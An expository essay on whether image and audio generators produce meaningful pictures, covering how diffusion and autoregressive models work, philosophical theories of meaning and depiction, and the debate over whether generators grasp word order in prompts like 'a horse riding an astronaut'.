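# Whether generative models produce meaningful content or only patterns that people interpret as meaning

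## How image and audio generators work, and the three questions in dispute

An image or audio generator is a neural network that produces pictures, video or sound, usually from a short text called a prompt. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the outputs come close to a set of examples. A user who types "an astronaut riding a horse" soon gets a picture that almost anyone would describe in the same words. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

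People disagree about whether an image generator understands any of what it draws. Some think it has learned something about astronauts, horses and riding, and uses this to produce the picture. Others think it has learned only which patches of colour tend to go with which words, and that the viewer interprets those patches as an astronaut and a horse. Much of the argument depends on what happens between the prompt and the picture, and on what the training of these networks includes and leaves out.

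### From a prompt to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the method could produce high-quality images, but its models took no text and only produced images like their training photographs, such as churches or bedrooms. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that needs much less computation and can be guided with text. Stable Diffusion, an open generator with millions of users, follows this design.

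The prompt goes first to the text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding of "horse" varies somewhat with the sentence around it, because the encoder mixes in information from the other words. Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, so its embedding of "horse" is partly shaped by pictures of horses. Many newer generators use a language model to encode the prompt.

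The picture of the astronaut starts as a grid of random numbers, which are not yet pixels. Rombach and colleagues first trained a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress pictures and restore them. Their text-to-image model works on the compressed version, which has one eighth of the original resolution along each side, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 cells with a few numbers in each. The compression mostly discards fine detail that people barely notice. No part of the random starting grid corresponds to a horse, and a different starting grid gives a different picture for the same prompt.

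The network then takes in the noisy grid, the embeddings of the prompt and a number for the current noise level, and estimates the noise in the grid. The program removes part of the estimated noise, feeds the slightly cleaner grid back in and repeats this process. Ho and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps for each picture, and Rombach and colleagues used 250 to test their text-to-image model. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), a study of the inner workings of Stable Diffusion, used 15.

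At every step, the network draws on the words through attention, an operation by which one part of a network's input takes information from other parts. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for each region of the grid, and two lists called a key and a value for each token. It compares a region's query with every token's key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and gives the region the weighted average of the tokens' values. A region whose query matches the key of "horse" therefore receives mostly the value of "horse". "Attention" is a technical term for this weighted averaging and doesn't imply that a mind is attending to anything.

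Researchers can plot these weights as a map for each word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows such maps for "bear" and "bird" at successive steps of a generation. Averaged over layers and steps, the maps match words to the regions of the picture they describe. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the averaged maps to guide the training of a separate model that takes in both pictures and text.

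Another technique makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. During training, engineers withhold the caption from some of the examples, often a tenth, so that the same network also learns to predict noise without text. When generating a picture, the program computes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. Rombach and colleagues found that this greatly improved their pictures. The close fit between a prompt and its picture is therefore partly due to this exaggeration, which happens outside the network.

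After the last step the second half of the autoencoder converts the finished grid into pixels, in a single pass.

### The training task

To train such a model, engineers take a captioned picture, compress it, mix in random noise of a random strength, and have the network predict the noise. For one example the error is

‖ε − f(z, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, z the noisy grid, t the noise level, c the encoded caption, and f the network, whose output is its prediction of ε. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences, number by number. Training lowers the average of this error over a vast number of pictures, captions and samples of noise.

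Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture, because the noisy grid mixes the two in known proportions. This is easy when the noise is light, but when it is heavy, hardly any of the picture remains and the caption becomes the best available clue. The network can then reduce its error only by using regularities that connect captions with pictures, such as that horses have four legs and riders sit on top. The formula scores how close the prediction came, regardless of how the network made it. A huge store of shallow correlations would lower the error, and so would something like a model of solid bodies in space. The fact that a network "only predicts noise" therefore does little to settle whether its output is meaningful.

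Nobody labels objects, depth or relations in this process, such as which pixels belong to the horse, how far away it is, or that the astronaut is above it. Chen and colleagues chose the first version of Stable Diffusion for their study because a later version received depth information.

The captions do name objects and relations, and they have become far more thorough than the fragments of web text that early models learned from. In *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and produces text, wrote a full paragraph about each of 168 million training images. Such a paragraph may well mention that a man sits on a horse and that a fence runs behind them. The generator thus gets descriptions of relations written by another model. But the training data still do not link the words to places in the picture, and the generator can learn that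 link only by lowering the error.

How a generator responds to a prompt can depend on superficial features such as its length. In a side experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on long captions and tested it with the short prompts of GenEval, a benchmark that checks pictures for the requested objects, counts and colours. It scored 0.17 out of 1. Repeating each prompt twelve times raised the same model's score to 0.49, and having a language model expand the prompts into paragraphs raised it to 0.73. The repetition would have told a person nothing new. But the model evidently already had the ability to draw the right things, so the low score was a poor measure of what it had learned in training.

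### What the text encoder contributes

In recent image generators, much of the work of interpreting a prompt seems to happen outside the text encoder, in the parts that produce the image. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, replaced the embedding of each word in a prompt with an average of that word's embeddings from unrelated sentences where it appeared at the same position. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but loses whatever the encoder had computed about its relations to the rest of the prompt.

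They tested this on three generators, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, and had a vision-language model compare the resulting pictures blind with pictures from the full embeddings. On most benchmarks, the model rated the pictures from the stripped embeddings no worse in at least about 65% of cases. It rated the pictures from the full embeddings no worse in 70% to 90% of cases. Human judges, on a subset of the prompts, saw no significant advantage for either method in about 60% of cases.

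Spingarn and colleagues call the two methods "on par", which is a bit generous given those figures. The stripped embeddings also did clearly worse on long prompts and on prompts that ask for lettering. Still, the image network must do much of the combining of words itself, since the stripped embeddings contain almost nothing that could do it. Two older generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1, failed almost completely under the same treatment, with rates of 4% and 0.2%. Both use an earlier network design, the U-Net, while the newer three are transformers, the design behind language models. Findings about how one generation of image models handles language may therefore not hold for the next.

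### Tokens and sound

Some generators don't use diffusion. An autoregressive generator represents a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predicts them one at a time, each from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a language model writes a sentence. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Halcyon, a model that generates a picture row by row as 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 64,000.

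Halcyon learned from 100 million captioned images and no other text. A version with 1.6 billion adjustable numbers still scored better (35.3 against 41.0, where lower is better) than a diffusion model whose text encoder was a language model trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. The score compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, so it reflects the quality of the pictures more than how well they match the prompt. But captioned pictures alone were enough to produce whatever connection Halcyon has between the word "horse" and the look of horses.

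Sound generators use the same two methods. Some use a diffusion model to produce a spectrogram from noise, just as it would produce a photograph. A spectrogram is an image of a sound, with time along one axis, pitch along the other and loudness shown as brightness. Another network then converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. Other generators compress sound into a sequence of audio tokens and predict them in order. The training examples are usually recordings paired with a description or transcript, without labels for which instrument is playing at a given moment.

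### The planning stage in current products

The products that most people use involve more steps between the prompt and the image. When OpenAI built image generation into ChatGPT, it switched from diffusion, which its earlier DALL·E used, to an autoregressive model (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026, it released a version with a "thinking mode". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), this mode adds reasoning and tool use to image generation, so the system can search the web and develop a basic prompt before it produces the final image. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes the model as planning the composition and reasoning about spatial relations before it generates any pixels. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro has a similar stage.

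OpenAI has since released versions 2.5 and 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* lists the latter. The model can even write out its reasoning in the image itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* explains that, to test version 2.5 for dangerous knowledge, staff told the model to generate an image with a visible scratchpad and a final answer, then graded the answer.

All this makes it harder to tell which part of a system is responsible for getting a picture right. A language model may expand "An astronaut riding a horse" into a paragraph that puts the astronaut in the saddle, the reins in his gloves and the horse's legs on the ground before the prompt reaches the image generator. If the picture then comes out right, the language model may have solved the hard part in words. Outsiders can hardly check, because OpenAI discloses little about its systems. The Next Web reported that the company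 declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture. OpenAI also describes the training data for Images 2.5 only in general terms. Researchers who want to examine how a generator works mostly have to use open models such as Stable Diffusion, which are often older and less capable than the commercial products.

### Three questions in one word

OpenAI says Images 2.5 is better at "understanding complex visual instructions". As a product claim, this means that more of the pictures come out as the customer wanted. In the dispute over generators, however, the word "understanding" conflates three questions.

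The first question is whether the output is about anything, a property philosophers call intentionality or, more plainly, "aboutness". A map is about a city, but a damp patch on a ceiling is not about anything, even if it looks like a face. The second question is whether the generator internally represents what it produces. It does so if some pattern of activity in the network tracks a property of the scene, such as distance from the viewer, and the network uses that pattern to make the picture. Chen and colleagues raise this question when they ask whether Stable Diffusion has memorised superficial correlations between words and pixel values or has learned an underlying model of objects and how they are typically positioned. The third question is whether representing the scene, if the generator does so, would amount to understanding it.

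Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A printing press can produce railway timetables, which are about trains, though nothing inside the press tracks a train. A car's navigation device tracks where the car is and uses that to choose its next instruction, but few people would say that it understands the town. A jockey who doodles loops during a phone call understands horses, but the loops aren't about anything. So someone could consistently hold that the picture of the astronaut is about an astronaut and that the network represented where the rider sits, but that it understood none of it.

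The three questions also call for different kinds of evidence. Experiments can test internal representation directly. Researchers train a small model, called a probe, to read a property from the network's activity, or they change the activity and check whether the picture changes as predicted. Such experiments alone cannot show that the picture is about a horse. That depends on what makes any picture a picture of its subject, which may be something about the people who make and use pictures. Two people could also agree on every measurement of a generator and still disagree about whether it understands, if one of them thinks that understanding requires a body, or experience, or a use for the knowledge beyond drawing.

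## Whether an output can mean something if its maker meant nothing

Those who deny that the picture of the astronaut is about an astronaut often compare it to an accident. In the best-known example, from Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), an ant crawls over a patch of sand and leaves a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expects most people to say that the ant has not drawn a picture of Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict anyone. People who see Churchill in the line are supplying that interpretation themselves.

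Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels told a similar story in their essay "Against Theory" (1982). Someone walking along a beach finds the first stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand, and while she reads it a wave washes up and leaves the second. According to *Against Theory, now with bots!*, a later defence of the essay, Knapp and Michaels allow only two kinds of explanation: either an agent capable of intentions wrote the lines, such as Wordsworth's ghost or a living sea, or a process such as erosion produced them. If erosion produced them, the marks are not even words, only "accidental likenesses of language". They thought the same about machines, where "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions".

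The philosopher John Searle gave the argument much of its vocabulary. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he distinguishes features that things have regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mass, from observer-relative features, such as being a bathtub. The meaning of ink marks is observer-relative, because the marks mean something only if people use and read them in a certain way. Philosophers call this derived meaning, in contrast to the original meaning of thoughts, which are about things without anyone interpreting them. Searle, whose Chinese room argument concerns whether a program could understand anything, held that running a program never gives a computer original meaning.

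Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a similar case about language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argue that people who read a fluent text automatically imagine someone who wants to tell them something. A language model has no such aim, so the coherence of its text is "in the eye of the beholder". The blog post *Do LLMs normalise or idealise* equates this argument with Knapp and Michaels's, and reports that the scholar Ryan Heuser rejects both because he considers the concern with authors' intentions outdated. That reply seems too quick, because a critic can ignore what Wordsworth intended and still assume that a person wrote the poem.

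For pictures, the argument comes to this:

1. A thing is about something only if its maker stands in the right relation to that something.
2. An image generator does not stand in that relation to horses, astronauts or anything else.
3. So its pictures are not about anything in themselves, and viewers supply the content.

None of these writers states the argument in quite this form, and they would disagree about what the "right relation" is. Knapp and Michaels require an intention, as do Bender and colleagues. Putnam also cares about causal contact with the thing referred to.

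Knapp and Michaels would also disagree with Searle about viewers. According to Knapp and Michaels, a walker who takes the effects of erosion for a poem is mistaken, and her mistake doesn't give the marks a meaning. Searle allows that people can give a thing meaning by using it as a sign. But the conclusion that generated pictures have only derived meaning is then weaker than it sounds, since on his view the same is true of every painting in the Louvre. Generated pictures would be a special case only if their meaning came from viewers alone, and Searle never restricted it to them. "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) locates the apparent aboutness of computers in the minds of the people who program them, use them, give them input and interpret their output, not all of whom are viewers.

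### Photographs that nobody intended

Most philosophers of language explain meaning in terms of people's intentions. *Depiction and Intention*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers, describes the same approach to art as highly controversial. An argument about a poem in the sand may therefore not apply to a picture.

Photographs are an obvious difficulty for the view that a picture's content depends on what its maker intended. Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, points out that snapshots often show things the photographer never meant to include, such as a passer-by or a relative whose head pops up. Even a photograph taken by accident is a picture of whatever was in front of the lens. Robert Hopkins, another philosopher of depiction, has argued that the camera's designer intended it to work this way. Newall objects that hardly anyone knows what camera designers intended,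 and he thinks people would read accidental photographs the same way even if Louis Daguerre had intended something else for his invention.

If premise 1 requires the maker to intend whatever the picture is about, photographs are a strong counterexample. The premise is more plausible if it requires only a causal relation. Putnam defended a condition of this kind for words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states that no word can refer to a thing without an "appropriate causal connection" to it. A camera has such a connection to the passer-by, since the photograph would not have shown him if he hadn't been there.

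But this wider reading makes it harder to defend premise 2, that the generator lacks the right relation. The ant's line would have been the same if Churchill had never lived, but a generator's pictures of horses look as they do largely because training fitted the network to captioned photographs of real horses. Changing "horse" to "camel" in the prompt also changes the animal in the picture, whereas nothing anyone says to the ant affects its line.

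The answer then depends on which causal connections are "appropriate", and Putnam did not think all of them were. Later in the same chapter he imagines a planet without trees, where a passing spaceship accidentally drops a picture of a tree. The inhabitants never guess what it shows. One of them now has a mental image exactly like an earthling's image of a tree, but Putnam denies that it represents a tree. He concedes that someone might disagree, because a strange causal chain does lead from real trees to the image. He therefore changes the story so that the picture came from spilled paint, with no causal chain from real trees. A sceptic could compare an image generator to the inhabitants in the first version, but the comparison is imperfect because the generator was trained on millions of such pictures with captions.

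The generator's link to horses also differs from a camera's, since no horse was in front of it when it made the picture. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued that photographs literally let people see the objects in them, because what a photograph shows doesn't depend on the photographer's beliefs. Magnus (2024), in *Generative AI and Photographic Transparency*, notes that a generated image's resemblance to the people named in a prompt doesn't depend on the user's beliefs either. Someone who believed Karl Marx was clean-shaven would presumably still get a picture of a bearded man.

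On the other side, the blog post *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022) cites a machine in Walton's essay that detects light and prints a description of the scene. Walton thought it obvious that reading the printout would not be seeing the scene. A generated picture of Marx also depends on words, both in the prompt and in the captions of the training pictures, so it may be closer to the printout than to a photograph. But paintings don't let people see their subjects in Walton's sense either, yet they still depict them, and the printout is plainly about the scene.

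### Wollheim's standard of correctness

The philosopher Richard Wollheim explained depiction through an experience he called seeing-in. Someone who looks at a portrait of a man is aware of the painted surface and at the same time sees a man in it. People can have the same experience with a cloud or a stain on a wall, so seeing-in alone isn't enough for depiction. Viewers can also see the wrong thing in a real picture. Newall, for example, can see a friend's face in Pontormo's portrait of a Florentine nobleman.

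Wollheim therefore added a standard of correctness, which settles what viewers ought to see in a picture. In his theory the maker's intention sets this standard. A surface depicts a thing if and only if

- viewers can see that thing in the surface, and
- the maker intends them to see it there.

This excludes the stain, which has no maker, and the friend, whom Pontormo did not intend anyone to see.

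Other philosophers kept the standard but disagreed about what sets it. Dominic Lopes proposed that the source of the picture's information sets it. Newall thinks the maker's intention sets it for paintings and drawings, and what was in front of the camera sets it for photographs. He reasons that people can rely on a skilled painter to convey what she means to convey and on a camera to record what was there, so each kind of picture has the standard that suits its main use. He asks, for example, whether someone would rather trust a doctor who worked from an untrained person's photographs or from an artist's drawings.

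Newall also imagines a community that decides by popular vote what each painting depicts. He thinks this is possible, but no known culture does it, because it would stop painters from using pictures to communicate. So in practice, people don't treat a picture's content as whatever viewers make of it. Anyone who thinks viewers supply the content of generated images has to either explain why these images work so differently from other pictures or accept that they have no correct content.

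In *Depiction and synthetic images*, Masotti (2026) argues that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the view that depiction requires the maker's intention. He considers three responses and is satisfied with none. One is to drop the requirement of intention, but theories that do so face counterexamples of their own. Another is to find some other intention that could meet the requirement, but he doubts that the candidates are plausible. The last is to accept that synthetic images depict nothing, which avoids the counterexamples but has implausible consequences, including for ethics. For instance, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with a fake nude of a real woman if it isn't a picture of her.

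*Deepfakes and depiction* (2023), by contrast, defends the intentional standard for deepfakes, arguing that their makers have about as much control as people who draw and paint. That is plausible for someone who picks a politician, finds footage of him and puts his face on another body, but less so for someone who types five words and leaves the rest to the generator.

Newall wrote before text-to-image generators existed, but his practical reasoning suggests that the prompt may set the standard for what a generated picture should depict. Generated pictures don't reliably record what was in front of a camera, but they fairly reliably convey what the prompt describes. Engineers often test generators on this basis. *DEPICT* (2026), a method for scoring how well pictures match their prompts, instructs a model that the prompt "describes what a correct image must depict". *Agentic Image Generation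 in the Wild* (2026) adds another standard by also giving its AI judge photographs of the real target, so a picture of a particular building can fit every word of the prompt and still look wrong.

But engineers use the test score to check whether the user got the picture he asked for, whereas Wollheim's standard is meant to settle what a picture depicts. A picture that fails the test may well depict something other than what the user requested.

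### What a generator inherits from its training data

The most detailed reply to the sceptical argument is Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They write about text, though they expect that much of it could extend to models with visual output. They start from the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, with no beliefs or intentions. They argue that even on this view, a model can produce new sentences that really mean something.

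Their account distinguishes basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have basic meaning, which only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. Copies of the page have derivative meaning because they are causally connected to what she wrote. No one has to supervise the copying. If a page falls out of the book and flies into a broken photocopier that is making copies by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

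Unlike a photocopier, however, a language model produces new text. To address this, Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks single words at random from human texts and prints them in a row. Each word keeps its meaning, but the row isn't a meaningful sentence, even if it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They then consider a program that takes a human sentence and swaps the name in it for another. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even though perhaps no one has thought it before. The difference is that the second program reliably preserves the sentence's structure, so the new sentence gets its form as well as its words from people.

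Lederman and Mahowald suggest a rough test, which is to ask whether the output would have a certain property if the training data had it and lack it if the data lacked it. For language models, the relevant property is intelligibility. They mostly produce intelligible text, and they would very likely produce gibberish if engineers had trained them on gibberish. Their sentences can therefore have derivative meaning even if the models mean nothing by them.

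Applying this to pictures takes some care, because words have meanings that a program can copy along with them, while a diffusion model starts from noise and a patch of brown pixels means nothing by itself. But Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar case, a program that learns from single letters, which don't refer to anything either. If such a program produced real words reliably enough, they say, that would be evidence that it was sensitive to the words in its data, and its words would have derivative meaning. The size of the pieces a model works with doesn't matter as long as the larger features carry over from its data.

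Image generators seem to pass the same test. A network trained on pictures of static would produce static. If engineers swapped the captions "horse" and "cow" throughout the training data, a user who typed "horse" would get a cow. On this account, the content of a generated picture comes from the people who took, drew and described the training pictures, and who meant many of those pictures to show horses. Viewers then find content that was already there, much as they do with a photocopy.

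One weakness of this reply is that Lederman and Mahowald leave "intelligibility" largely undefined, and it is even less clear what the term would cover in pictures. A sceptic could also point to the eyespots on some butterflies' wings. If these imitate the eyes of larger animals, as many biologists think, then they look like eyes because real eyes scared off predators over many generations. But few people would call them pictures of eyes. So a thing can cause a likeness of itself to develop without that likeness being a picture. A defender of generators can answer that they are trained on pictures and descriptions, which already have meaning, while evolution had no such material. This seems right, but it makes the meaning of a generator's output depend on meaning that people put into the training data.

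Sceptics can also accept the whole causal story but say that it explains only why the picture looks like a horse. A painter who paints a horse also presents it to other people in a particular way. Aperture's *What Is Realism in the Age of AI* makes a similar criticism of the generated image, saying that it "tricks us into attributing a point of view to a synthetic depiction". Viewers respond as if somebody had seen something and wanted to share it. On this view, the image still depicts a horse, and viewers wrongly add only the point of view.

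### Whose intention counts

Lederman and Mahowald found that names invented by a model are a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a new name for that person and state facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody in the training data had called him that, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the data.

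One explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this view some credence should treat such cases as evidence that language models have intentions. That would threaten premise 2 even on Knapp and Michaels's strict reading, since they left it open whether computers could have intentions. *Against Theory, now with bots!* maintains that the answer still seems to be no.

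The evidence is thinner for a plain image generator such as Stable Diffusion. It returns a picture for each prompt, and nobody can ask it afterwards whom or what it meant. A system that both writes and draws is a better candidate. Someone could ask ChatGPT to invent an animal, name it, draw it, and then draw it again asleep. If it kept to the same animal, an interpretationist might say that it intended the name to apply to that animal, though perhaps more because of its language model than its image generator.

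Those who deny that the machine has intentions can still argue that its output gets meaning from people's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider several people whose intentions might matter. The engineers might have intended the model's output to have meaning, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team builds a model to chat with people, and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's sentences meant anything.

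Meaning might also come from readers. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover, whom *Against Theory, now with bots!* criticises at length, hold that "meaning resides in the receiver of information". In their version of the beach story, a walker finds what looks like a peace symbol in the sand at a time of political unrest, and they think it doesn't matter that the tide made it. The literary theorist Toril Moi also sees no reason to deny that the words on the beach are words, since readers immediately recognise them. Lederman and Mahowald think a reader-based theory is the most promising option for someone who wants to keep treating language models as mere technology. But they worry that people understand a sentence blown into the sand by the wind just as well as one written by a person, so the theory still has to explain why only the written one has meaning.

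The person who writes the prompt is the most natural candidate for the source of a generated picture's meaning. If she asks for an astronaut riding a horse, she usually intends viewers to see that. She may also reject several pictures before keeping one. *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022) mentions that the generator Midjourney typically produced four images to begin with. *Growing the Image* (Young and Terrone 2024) compares making generated images to gardening. The comparison fits this mixture of control and waiting, since a gardener decides to have roses along the wall but doesn't decide where each leaf goes.

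She can also use the finished picture to communicate. Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, argues that realistic synthetic media reduce people's ability to show one another things but may give them more ways to tell one another things. Someone who posts the picture of the astronaut can't use it to show that the ride took place, but she can use it to tell her friends what she has in mind for a book cover. The picture then has the kind of meaning that Knapp and Michaels require.

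Lederman and Mahowald object that a model's output can have meaning without any intention behind the prompt. They imagine a program that feeds random prompts to a language model and by chance hits on one that makes sense. A similar program might happen to send "an astronaut riding a horse" to an image generator, and the picture could be identical, pixel for pixel, to one that a person had requested. Most people would probably say that it still shows an astronaut on a horse. Knapp and Michaels would presumably be unmoved, since they don't count the marks in the sand as a real poem even though they are identical to one. But the sea is no more likely to produce a stanza of Wordsworth than any other arrangement of marks, while the generator produces riders on horses whenever it receives those words, whoever or whatever sent them.

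### From the cloud to the backwards picture

A face in a cloud is the easiest case, because it isn't a picture by either an intentional or a causal standard. Nobody intended it, and the cloud would have had the same shape if faces had never existed. The same is true of the ant's line, even though it resembles Churchill. But it takes more to be a picture of Churchill than to be a picture of a man. The philosopher Nelson Goodman distinguished a picture that represents an actual horse from a "horse-picture", a kind of picture that need not represent any actual horse. The generated image of an astronaut only has to be an astronaut-picture, since no particular astronaut is in question.

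An accidental photograph has a subject because of what was in front of the camera, even though nobody intended it. A police sketch is connected to its subject through words. The artist has never seen the robber and knows only what a witness tells her, but the sketch is still of the robber, even if it looks more like his neighbour. A generative model working from a user's prompt is in a similar position. Unlike the model, though, the artist knows there is a robber and wants people to recognise him, and a sceptic will say that the sketch is about the robber only because of this.

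Some generators produce faces without a prompt. The website This Person Does Not Exist became known for this in 2019, showing a new and often convincing portrait at every visit. If a portrait shows a woman with grey eyes, then on a strict reading of Wollheim it doesn't depict grey eyes, because no user or engineer intended viewers to see them. The engineers' general intention to produce faces might help, but it is open to the same objections as Daguerre's intentions. The causal standard gives a better result because the picture, unlike the cloud, would not look like this if there had been no photographs of faces to train on. It is a face-picture, but it does not depict any particular person, and a doctor could learn nothing about anyone's health from a mole on its cheek. If a novelist later picks it as the portrait of her heroine, her intention can make it a picture of the heroine as well.

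In the astronaut example, the training data and the user's intention mostly support the same description of the picture, so people with different theories can accept it. They disagree about details that nobody requested. Suppose the picture includes a small dog behind the horse that the user didn't ask for and may not have noticed. By Wollheim's conditions the picture doesn't depict a dog, although anyone who looks closely can see one. The intentionalist can reply that the user adopted the whole picture when she kept it, as a photographer might adopt a lucky snapshot. But this implies that the picture didn't depict a dog until she saved it, which is hard to believe.

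In the last case, a user types "a horse riding an astronaut" and gets a picture of what looks like an astronaut riding a horse. The picture fails Wollheim's first condition for the intended scene, because nobody can see a horse riding an astronaut in it. It also fails his second condition for the visible scene, because the user, the only person involved, did not intend anyone to see an astronaut riding a horse. So the picture depicts neither scene, though it may still depict a horse and an astronaut, since the user did intend those. A human illustrator who misread the request would cause no such puzzle, because she would have intended what she drew. Using the prompt alone as the standard doesn't help, since it describes a scene that isn't in the picture.

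A standard based on the training data gives the ordinary answer that the picture shows an astronaut riding a horse, because the generator learned what riding looks like from pictures of riders. Someone who holds that synthetic images depict nothing can reply that people would also agree about the ant's caricature of Churchill, so their agreement proves little. But the ant's line resembles Churchill by coincidence, and people agree about it because they already know his face. To explain why the generator put the rider on top, one has to mention the people who photographed riders and wrote the captions.

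## Whether generators grasp how words combine: the astronaut and the horse

The prompt "a horse riding an astronaut" comes from a dispute. In May 2022, Google's generator Imagen failed to draw this scene, although it could easily draw an astronaut riding a horse. The two phrases contain the same words but differ in meaning, because the meaning of a phrase depends on both its words and how they combine. Linguists call this compositionality. A generator that ignored word order would still get most prompts right, because people mostly ask for things in their usual arrangement.

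The astronaut had become famous a month earlier, when OpenAI presented its generator DALL·E 2. Technology Review called the picture "a milestone in AI's journey to make sense of the world", and Google then credited Imagen with a "deep level of language understanding". In *Horse rides astronaut*, an essay from that May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared such claims to the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by stamping out the answers. Hans was watching his master, who unwittingly showed him when to stop, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

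The usual scene could give a generator such a cue. Training pictures show plenty of people on horses, so a network that uses the words "astronaut", "horse" and "riding" but not their order has a good chance of putting the astronaut on the horse. Asking for a horse riding an astronaut removes that cue. Google's paper on Imagen showed four attempts at this reversed prompt, and all four were wrong.

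Researchers who disagreed with Marcus offered other explanations on Twitter. Joscha Bach suggested, half in jest, that Imagen had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni thought it had failed to draw the scene because it had acquired some common sense, and Gašper Beguš wondered whether it had learned which arrangements are likely. Someone else blamed the captions. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, reported that Imagen could draw a horse riding an astronaut if the prompt was worded differently.

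### Marcus's argument

Marcus took the successful rewording as proof that his critics were wrong. His argument runs as follows:

1. Imagen can draw a horse riding an astronaut, since it did so for Neyshabur.
2. It fails when the prompt is simply "a horse riding an astronaut".
3. So it does not understand that phrase.
4. So its success with "an astronaut riding a horse" may not come from understanding either, but from something closer to keyword matching.

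Neyshabur's picture shows that Imagen could draw the scene. Marcus goes too far in thinking that it also rules out the other explanations, including Beguš's. A generator may in effect weigh the words of a prompt against what pictures usually look like. The many pictures of people riding horses might then outweigh the plain phrase but not a more explicit wording. People do something similar when they hear "man bites dog" in a noisy room and think the dog bit the man. Marcus could fairly answer that Imagen had no noise to contend with, and that a competent reader of English doesn't need a second wording when the first is clear. But the failure is then a matter of how much weight the network gives to word order, and training could increase that weight.

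Marcus also writes that the failure on the plain phrase "can only have one explanation", which is that the system doesn't understand it. In one sense this is hard to dispute, since a user who types the phrase doesn't get what it describes. But the failure is weaker evidence about what the network has learned, because the form of a prompt can also cause a failure, as it did when Zeng and colleagues gave their model short prompts. Marcus also had little evidence to work with, since Google didn't let him use Imagen, and he called his own analysis "science from the tea leaves".

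The claim about keyword matching matters most, because it concerns prompts that generators get right. Keyword matching would produce the same kind of picture for both word orders, usually the more common scene. Imagen's results fit that pattern, but one pair of phrases can't show that a network always ignores word order. Marcus also had a theoretical reason to expect poor results from wider tests. These generators receive a phrase as a string of words and never derive a syntactic tree, the branching structure that linguists use to show which words belong together.

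### Tests of DALL·E 2

Marcus had already tested DALL·E 2 shortly after its release. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) reports on 14 prompts aimed at suspected weaknesses, with ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, and none produced ten. One image correctly showed an elephant behind a tree, with its trunk visible on one side and its back legs on the other. No image showed Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington did chin-ups, and only one showed anybody touching his toes. In one run, half of the oil paintings of a couple in the rain "with no umbrellas" included an umbrella.

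Marcus and colleagues point out that the right measure depends on the use. An illustrator can pick the best of ten images, but a safety-critical system has to be right every time. People who disagree about later generators often also disagree about which measure to use.

The first large test, *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022), combined 15 basic relations, such as "in", "on", "pushing" and "helping", with randomly chosen things and creatures to make 75 short prompts. DALL·E 2 produced 18 images for each prompt, and 169 people marked the ones that matched. On average they accepted 22% of the images. They accepted 17% for physical relations such as "on" and 28% for relations that involve an agent, such as "kicking".

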